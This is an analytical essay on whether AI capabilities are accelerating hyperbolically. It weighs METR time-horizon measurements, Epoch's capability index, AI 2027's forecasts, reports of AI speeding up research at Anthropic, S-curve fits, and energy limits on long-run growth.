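On the two broadest public measures, AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before, but neither record shows hyperbolic growth. A single step up to a faster, steady pace fits both records about as well as continuous acceleration. In November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress inside one company, Anthropic, had roughly doubled over the past year. This is the best evidence so far of a second speed-up, but one year of data can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

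### Three shapes

On a logarithmic plot, exponential growth is a straight line, and a single change in the growth rate bends it once. Growth is hyperbolic if each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, so the line keeps getting steeper. The table shows how many months growth takes under each pattern.

| Doublings completed | 7 months each | 7 months each for the first four, then 4 months | 7 months, then 8% less each time |
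|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 24.8 |
| 8 | 56 | 44 | 42.6 |
| 16 | 112 | 76 | 64.4 |
| 24 | 168 | 108 | 75.7 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 87.5 |

The last column is a hyperbola with a feedback exponent B of only 0.12. Over the first eight doublings, it never differs from the single step by more than about three months, which is less time than one doubling takes. Estimates of AI time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling, so eight doublings of data aren't enough to tell the two patterns apart. METR's measurements from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 cover slightly fewer than eight.

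The growth rate of a total can also rise because its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate increases. This is a small-scale example of Hanson's sum of exponentials, in which the total can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part.

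### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It uses estimates where it has no reliable time.

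Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

probability of success = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon only a little over one hour.

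A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people whose work is timed know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee, not an experienced one, could do in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most real work because a program has to be able to score the result.

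### How the start date changes the trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current one and refitted the trend. The table gives the doubling time in days for three starting years.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Current tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(The current suite's figure for 2019 uses the original estimates for the three oldest models.)

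The three periods overlap, and every row includes the models released since 2024. A single step to a faster pace would therefore make the doubling times in the right-hand column fall from row to row, even if they did not shrink continually. The change of tasks also steepened the trend, without any change in the models. It lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

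Splitting the record into non-overlapping periods gives a different result. The next table uses METR's January estimates for four models released on the dates shown.

| Period | First and last model | Horizon (minutes) | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to November 2023 | Two versions of GPT-4 | 3.5 to 3.6 | Almost no growth |
| November 2023 to February 2025 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.6 to 60 | 117 |
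| February to November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 320 | 113 |

Horizons barely grew during most of 2023 and then grew at a nearly constant rate for two years. The doubling time up to November 2025 is 151 days if measured from March 2023, but 116 days if measured from November 2023. The later start leaves out eight months of almost no growth, so the trend looks faster even though the later models are the same.

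These figures are rough because each is based on two models. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which puts the last doubling time anywhere from 76 to 182 days. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that the ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously the more capable model. The measure is too noisy to show whether the pace changed within a single year, though it can show a trend over several years.

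Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. METR (2026), a note by one of the measure's main authors, reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the 2025 paper, or doubled every three and a half months. It also warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Poleg, who charts METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. METR's January figure for that period was 131 days, so the newer models hardly changed the estimate. It should have fallen further if doubling times had been shrinking quickly, though a correction METR made in March also limited the fall.

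### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

The correction removed a penalty in the fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. METR (2026) reported in March that the correction had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Older models' horizons changed less, so the error had made growth look somewhat faster than it was.

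Other reasonable choices also lower the latest values. The curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails very easy tasks, but models sometimes do, and each such failure flattens the curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and reached 50% sooner, at 9 hours instead of 12.

The choice of tasks has an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks at which this model is unusually good. Starting from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the full suite implies a doubling time of 97 days over the following year, while the private tasks alone imply about 122 days. Growth therefore sped up only if the public tasks are included.

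In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its tasks take people eight hours or more, METR timed people on just five of those, and no task is longer than 30 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, the estimate of where its success rate falls to half depends mainly on the assumed curve, not the data. Errors in the task lengths make this worse, because the tasks that appear longest are often ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR's tentative adjustment for these errors lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by another 25% to 40%.

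Testing for a hyperbola is hard here because the patterns in the first table separate only after many doublings, and the suite ran out of long tasks after about eight.

In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted AI time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. That result predates most of the recent growth.

### Epoch's index and the break of 2024

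Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was created by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI explained when it introduced the index that a model rates as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

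To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took the 17 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 that had the highest index score when they came out. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one that fitted best, 8 April 2024. Before that date the index rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterwards it rose by 15.5. The same method gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024 when applied to METR's time horizons.

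The evidence for the break is moderate. The two-line model has a better Bayesian information criterion than a single line (47.0 against 50.4), so the data favour it by a factor of about 5.7. It also scored better in about 80% of the datasets that Epoch made by resampling the original. But the criterion treats the date of the break as one ordinary parameter, which is too small a penalty for a date chosen by searching through thousands. The 90% range is March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up. Epoch did not compare the break with smooth acceleration, though it had noted in an earlier discussion of its method that real accelerations might be more continuous.

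Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight curves, including a hyperbola, predicted four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. On these, two straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

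The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which suits software and mathematics because work in those fields is easy to check automatically. The speed-up may therefore not extend to other work.

Epoch acknowledges that several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well as the pair of lines, and that it can't determine a precise growth rate. Its eight candidates also didn't include the most relevant curve for time horizons, an ordinary hyperbola in hours. Epoch instead fitted a hyperbola to the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the horizon itself grow much faster than the growth equation implies.

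Since the break, the index has risen at a nearly constant pace. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fits a straight line that rises 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier ones. The top score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If progress had been accelerating continuously, the second figure should have been larger. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September, when the trend line was about 2.5 points above its score.

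### A scale without natural units

The growth law of the index depends on its scale, as with any measure of intelligence, so even an upward curve would not by itself show hyperbolic growth. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A growth rate also requires a meaningful zero, which IQ lacks, so going from 130 to 150 is not a 15% increase in intelligence.

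In the kind of statistical model that Epoch uses, each extra point on the index multiplies an AI model's odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor. A steady gain of 14 points a year is therefore linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the odds. If someone equally chose to define capability as 1/(200 − index), the same progress would follow a hyperbola that becomes infinite when the index reaches 200, in early 2029 at the current pace.

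The index can show a change of pace on a fixed scale, and it showed one in 2024. Time horizons have a natural unit, the hour, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks takes as much improvement as going from one-month to two-month tasks.

### Forecasts built on shrinking doublings

Some forecasters think longer time horizons are easier to double. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. One of the models behind its dates gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of METR's time horizon would take about 10% less time than the one before.

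Suppose the current doubling takes 4 months. The total for all later doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

and B is about 0.15. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and counts 2,000 working hours to a year.

| Doublings | Horizon | Months, each doubling 10% shorter | Months, fixed doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 working months | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 working years | 26 | 40 |
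| 20 | 8,400 working years | 35 | 80 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 40 | never |

The date depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the trend reaches infinity in 80 months, and if it takes 15% less, in 27 months. The record so far is not enough to distinguish an 8% reduction per doubling from no continuing reduction.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal objected that the assumption had little support in the data and largely determined the result. For example, the 40 months are calculated without using today's horizon. Even the time needed to reach a finite goal hardly depends on it. A system that started with a horizon of one minute would reach eight working years in 35 months, only nine months later than one that started with 16 hours, almost a thousand times as long.

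Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the technical criticisms and revised the model, but continued to defend superexponential growth. The forecasters argued that if AI eventually does tasks of every length at least as well as people, its horizon must become infinite at some date, which exponential growth would never achieve. They also expected each increase in task length to require fewer new skills than the last.

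The argument is sound, because an infinite horizon in METR's terms only means that the success rate never falls below half, however long the task, and a system could achieve that with finite intelligence. But this doesn't show that the doublings have already begun to shrink, or that they shrink by 10%. The forecasters' organisation, the AI Futures Project, later replaced the model with one in which horizons depend on computing power and research progress instead of directly on the date. Doublings can still become easier in the new model, so it needs a similar assumption. It also represents AI's contribution to research explicitly, so researchers can try to measure that contribution.

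### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most detailed measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The scores use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

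METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributes most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

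Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

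A doubling at Anthropic seems to conflict with Epoch's steady 14 points a year. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic was catching up. On Epoch's figures, Anthropic's best public model gained 12.9 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and 22.4 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic began the second period three points behind GPT-5 and ended it in the lead, so it had to improve faster than the frontier. Extending the second period to 1 September, with no better public model from Anthropic, also lowers the ratio to 1.3.

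METR's estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released. Globaia, a website that summarises the report, says this is the main reason METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Mowshowitz gives as about 1.7. Internal models show progress that the public record misses, but they enter the data months earlier than they would on release. If older models are dated from release and the newest from the end of training, a three-month gap between the two makes 15 months of progress appear to take 12. That could explain some of the speed-up, but not a factor of 1.9.

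Measures of research activity are harder to interpret than benchmark scores. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads, 26% in August, could rise without faster progress if people would have done the same work just as quickly. It also can't exceed 100%, so it can't grow hyperbolically for long. The amount of code can also rise without faster progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) infers that AI coding tools alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but notes that others at METR disagree.

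Self-reported productivity gains are much larger. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. These estimates came from interviews and informal polls. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

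Even if the twelvefold gain is real, the pace only doubled. That would make the pace proportional to labour to the power of 0.28, close to labour's one-third share of the cost of developing a leading model. Experiments, computing power and waiting time may account for the rest, or employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

Hyperbolic growth requires the pace to keep rising as the models improve. The index has perhaps had two such rises, in April 2024 across the industry and in October 2025 at Anthropic. Each roughly doubled the pace, and they were 18 months apart. If the pace doubles every 18 months, the index grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. But the frontier also gained about 23 points between the two dates. If the pace doubles every 23 points, the next intervals last 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the index becomes infinite in April 2027. The two rises fit both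 rules equally well. They also give little reason to extrapolate, because the first came with reasoning models and only the second has much to do with AI doing research.

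## Can an S-curve be told from a hyperbola in advance?

An S-curve usually can't be told from a hyperbola in advance. It looks much like an exponential or a hyperbola until growth has covered a good part of the distance to its ceiling, and by then the turn is close. Critics are right that every growth process saturates, but that doesn't establish when the turn will come. Some forecasters have fitted S-curves to historical milestones and to AI time horizons, and placed the turn near the present. So far it has come later than they expected, or not at all.

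### How faint the early signal is

A logistic curve with a ceiling K grows at the rate g·(1 − y/K), where g is the rate it would have with no ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, it grows 1% more slowly than an exponential with the same g (1.98% a year instead of 2%), and at 10% of the ceiling, 10% more slowly. A forecaster who can measure growth rates only to within 10% will not notice the slowdown before the curve reaches 10% of the ceiling. It is then about three doubling times from K/2, where its yearly increase is largest.

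Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. It starts at 1 and at first doubles about once a year. A forecaster measures it in years 0 to 5, with an error of about 10% each time, and tries fitting two other curves, a logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 and a plain exponential.

| Year | True curve, ceiling 100 | Fitted curve, ceiling 1,000 | Fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
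| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| 6 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| 8 | 72 | 155 | 178 |
| 10 | 91 | 401 | 642 |
| 15 | 99.7 | 945 | 15,900 |

Both fitted curves start with a growth rate about 7% too low, which hides the bend. They stay within 6% of the true curve up to year 5, so the data can't rule out either one. They clearly diverge from it in year 6, when the quantity has already reached 39% of its ceiling.

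The date of the turn is less uncertain than the ceiling. The true curve reaches half its ceiling after 6.6 years and the fitted logistic after 10.6. The time left before the halfway point is ln(K/y − 1)/g, so a ceiling ten times as high delays it by only about 3.3 doubling times, or little more than a year for a quantity that doubles every four months.

### What a ceiling can explain

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, whatever its ceiling, so a single logistic cannot explain data in which that rate rises. The growth rate of world population rose for about three centuries.

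A ceiling can explain why acceleration ends. Adding one to the hyperbolic equation with B = 1 gives

dy/dt = s·y²·(1 − y/K)

The growth rate, s·y·(1 − y/K), now rises until y reaches K/2 and then falls. When y is 1% of the ceiling K, the growth rate is again only 1% below that of a pure hyperbola, so early on the two curves are as hard to tell apart as a logistic and an exponential.

Even a visible peak in the growth rate is not enough to determine the ceiling. World population growth peaked in about 1970, at roughly 3.7 billion people. The logistic equation would put the ceiling at twice that, or 7.4 billion, but the world passed that level in about 2015 while still growing by more than 1% a year. The equation assumes that crowding slows growth in strict proportion to size, which may not be true.

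### One technology after another

Believers in continued growth often accept that each technology saturates, but argue that a new one then takes over. Whether the total grows exponentially depends on how high the later S-curves rise and how soon they start. Each row of the table shows the sum of three logistic curves, each initially growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year.

| Ceilings | Halfway points (year) | Total in year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
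|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 100, 1,000 | 10, 20, 30 | 5.7 | 67 | 609 | 1,103 | 1,110 |
| 10, 100, 1,000 | 10, 30, 40 | 5.0 | 11 | 67 | 609 | 1,103 |
| 10, 5, 2.5 | 10, 20, 30 | 5.0 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 17.5 |

The first row grows roughly tenfold per decade from year 10 to year 30, which looks exponential. The second row's growth rate rises after year 20 because the second gap between technologies is half as long as the first. If later gaps kept halving and ceilings kept rising tenfold, the halfway points would converge on year 50 and the trend would be hyperbolic, with B about 0.3. The third row flattens out. All three totals level off once the last technology matures.

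In year 10 the totals are nearly equal because the first technology supplies most of each total. Telling which row describes the future requires evidence about the second and third technologies, and the record of the first contains almost none.

Airspeed records rose with each new generation of engine, then stopped rising. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes three or four generations, each of which improved until it neared its limits. A better engine replaced each one until the last, which reached about 3,500 km/h. No government or company has had enough reason to pay for the next.

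Computing is the best-known case of a succession that continued. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a late stage in Kurzweil's series of computing technologies. Within that stage, processor speed has already saturated. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, ran at about 740,000 cycles a second, and its fastest chips of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, some 5,000 times as fast. Over the next twenty years the top speed less than doubled, because faster chips overheated. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and AI developers moved their work to graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once.

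Anyone who predicted that computing would stop getting cheaper once clock speeds stopped rising would therefore have been wrong. But the successors to faster clock speeds have not made growth speed up, even though far more researchers work on chips. This record resembles the first row of the table more than the second, and it doesn't show how high the next curve will be.

### A peak in the rate of change

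Kurzweil used Theodore Modis's list of milestones as evidence of acceleration, but Modis interpreted the same list as an S-curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline.

His method assigns each milestone an importance equal to the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so

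complexity added = constant / years to the next milestone

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis fits a logistic curve to the accumulated complexity of 28 milestones. He plots it against each milestone's number instead of its date, because the events crowd together too much on a calendar. He places the curve's midpoint almost exactly at the last milestone, the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

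For comparison he also fits an exponential. If complexity grows exponentially with the milestone number, the time gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor, here about 2.1, so their sum is finite. His exponential is therefore a hyperbola in calendar time, with a singularity in about 2021, and comparing the two fits means comparing an S-curve with a hyperbola.

| Milestone | Date from the S-curve | Date from the exponential in milestone number |
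|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Past data hardly distinguish an S-curve from a hyperbola. Modis reports that an S-curve and an exponential fit comparably well except at the most recent point, which the exponential overestimates. In 2002 he chose the S-curve because of the quality of the fit and "common sense". *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the milestones could follow the first half of a logistic S-curve or the run-up to a singularity.

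The hyperbola has failed, since nobody observed the five new milestones it predicted by 2021. The S-curve has done better, though still not well. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years ahead of his forecast. He refitted the curve to human history alone, starting with the control of fire, which moved its peak from the Internet to about three-quarters of the way from there to AI. He now expects the next milestone in 2050–2052 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

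By Modis's dates, the gaps between milestones since the Renaissance have been 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. None is longer than the one before, so the rate of change as he measures it has not yet fallen, and the decline appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve. Modis acknowledges that the milestones before the Renaissance follow a pure exponential, so only the last few gaps determine the ceiling.

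The result also depends on what counts as a milestone. To illustrate how people overrate recent events, Modis once cited a suggestion that he add Facebook to the list. Yet the 14th milestone in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". If he recognises another milestone before 2050, the peak will move again.

### Scores that cannot pass 100%

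Many measures of AI produce an S-curve automatically. Suppose an AI system's odds of answering a test question correctly rise tenfold each year. If it scores 1% in the first year, it scores 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% in the next four. The yearly gain in the score peaks and then shrinks, although the odds grow at a constant rate. The score of a system whose odds grew hyperbolically would also level off at 100%.

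*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a recent case in which a model's test score was close to the maximum while its ability was years ahead of a forecast. The test measures how long a task an AI system can do without first writing out its reasoning. An earlier study with the same tasks, using data up to April 2026, had forecast that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and probably manages 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model gets nearly all of the tasks right.

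### S-curves fitted to time horizons

METR's time horizon has no upper limit, so a plateau in it would mean more than a plateau in a test score. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that one might be near. They took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁·date + δ₂)))

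where γ is the ceiling and δ₁ and δ₂ set the pace and timing. The fitted curve had its turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons. The S-curve has three constants instead of two, and Ge and colleagues chose them to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR's method minimises errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, a ten-minute error counts the same whether the true horizon is ten seconds or three hours, so the latest models dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

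The simple S-curve failed almost at once. A logistic levels off at twice its value at the turning point. METR's original estimate for GPT-5, released two months after the curve's turning point, was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be above four and a half hours. On the same set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.8 hours. METR published that result in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the paper's 15 models did not include Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours. METR's range for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, but even the low end is above the ceiling.

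Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, in which the horizon is a product of two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from a model's initial training, and reasoning ability from later training. In this forecast, the turning point for base ability falls in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

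Both forecasts were too low. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of just under seven hours for July 2026, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already exceeded in February. There was no plateau in the autumn either. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

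The two-part model depends on an assumption about future technologies, as stacked S-curves always do. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of equally spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one passes its turning point, and then levels off. The product's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and each of those falls from the start, so the product's growth rate falls too. But the theorem assumes a fixed number of S-curves. Ge and colleagues accept that the forecast depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that they can't tell this from their data. Even so, the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

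*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* models ability and task difficulty together and tries four shapes for the growth of ability, one of them an S-curve. All four fit METR's results up to GPT-5.2 about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. If horizons grow exponentially, they reach 125 years of human work in about July 2032. On an accelerating curve they reach it in December 2029, and on the S-curve they almost never do. The analysis also tries a curve with a finite-time singularity. The estimated date of the singularity stays close to the one assumed at the start, so the data contain almost no information about it.

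METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". The second reason is stronger. A logistic with a distant ceiling fits as well as an exponential, but nobody can estimate where that ceiling is.

The scale of the measure can also create a bend or hide one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best horizon passed through this easier range between November 2023 and February 2025, then kept doubling at about the same pace. AI ability may therefore have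 grown faster in 2025 without a visible bend in the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

Progress on METR's tasks may also differ from progress in ordinary work. In the November update, AI systems designed new tests for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post on the writer Ramez Naam's website, reports that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. That is evidence of slower growth on messy work, but four months of data cannot show whether there is a ceiling.

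### Plateaus that did not arrive

Forecasters have made the same mistake outside AI. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first among premature S-curves. It ranks the solar power projections in the annual *World Energy Outlook* second, which repeatedly showed new installations levelling off while they went on growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates are third, and they repeatedly showed the fall about to slow. The list leaves out errors in the other direction, such as von Foerster's population curve, which failed because growth did slow down.

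If nobody understands what drives a trend, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. For a trend of age a, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x/(a + x)

If the rapid growth of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and under the rule it has a 22% chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting seven more. If the present trend began only with the speed-up of April 2024, it was about 2.6 years old in November 2026, and the chance that it ends within two years is 43%. The rule doesn't show what comes next, because a trend can end by speeding up or by levelling off.

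## What limits do finite resources and slow inputs set?

Infinite output is physically impossible, and growth in energy use has to stop somewhere. But the physical ceiling is thousands of times higher than present energy use, so these limits don't show that growth must stop soon. Slow inputs, such as work that machines can't do, could hold growth back much earlier. The size of this effect depends on how easily other inputs can replace the slow ones, which economists have found hard to measure.

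### How far away is the energy limit?

People use energy at an average rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, reflects roughly 30% of it and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Energy use can therefore grow about 6,000-fold before it equals the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. At a growth rate of g, this takes

years = ln(6,000) / ln(1 + g)

The table applies the same formula to a lower and a higher limit.

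| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 1°C | 84 | 195 | 46 | 17 |
| Energy use equals absorbed sunlight | 6,000 | 383 | 91 | 33 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 2 × 10¹³ | 1,345 | 321 | 117 |

The first row matters because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Heat from fossil fuels, nuclear power or sunlight collected in space adds to what the Earth must radiate away, and the Earth radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If human activity released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), from 15°C to about 69°C. If energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, the temperature would reach the boiling point of water 26 years later. These figures leave out feedbacks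 such as extra water vapour, which would make the warming happen sooner.

Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem, because they use sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway. But they can't supply more energy than the sunlight that reaches them.

### Can output grow without more energy?

The limit on energy limits output only if output needs energy in a fixed proportion, and so far the proportion hasn't been fixed. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while energy use rose by about half.

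The physicist Tom Murphy doubts that this can continue indefinitely. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), he considers an economy that keeps growing after its energy use levels off. At 2% growth and a constant energy price, energy's share of spending would fall about 2,800-fold in 400 years. Murphy finds this absurd, because a single buyer could then afford all the energy, and every activity depends on it. The price would have to rise, and he concludes that growth would stop.

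Economists reply that output measures what people value, so it can grow without using more energy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that the resources needed for each unit of output could in theory fall as fast as output rises. His example is ENIAC, an early electronic computer that drew about 150 kilowatts. A modern desktop computer uses roughly ten trillion times less energy per calculation.

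Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and the desktop computer in that example uses about 7.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per calculation. If each calculation erases at least one bit, efficiency can double at most 31 more times. Computers that erase nothing could in principle do better, but nobody has built a practical one.

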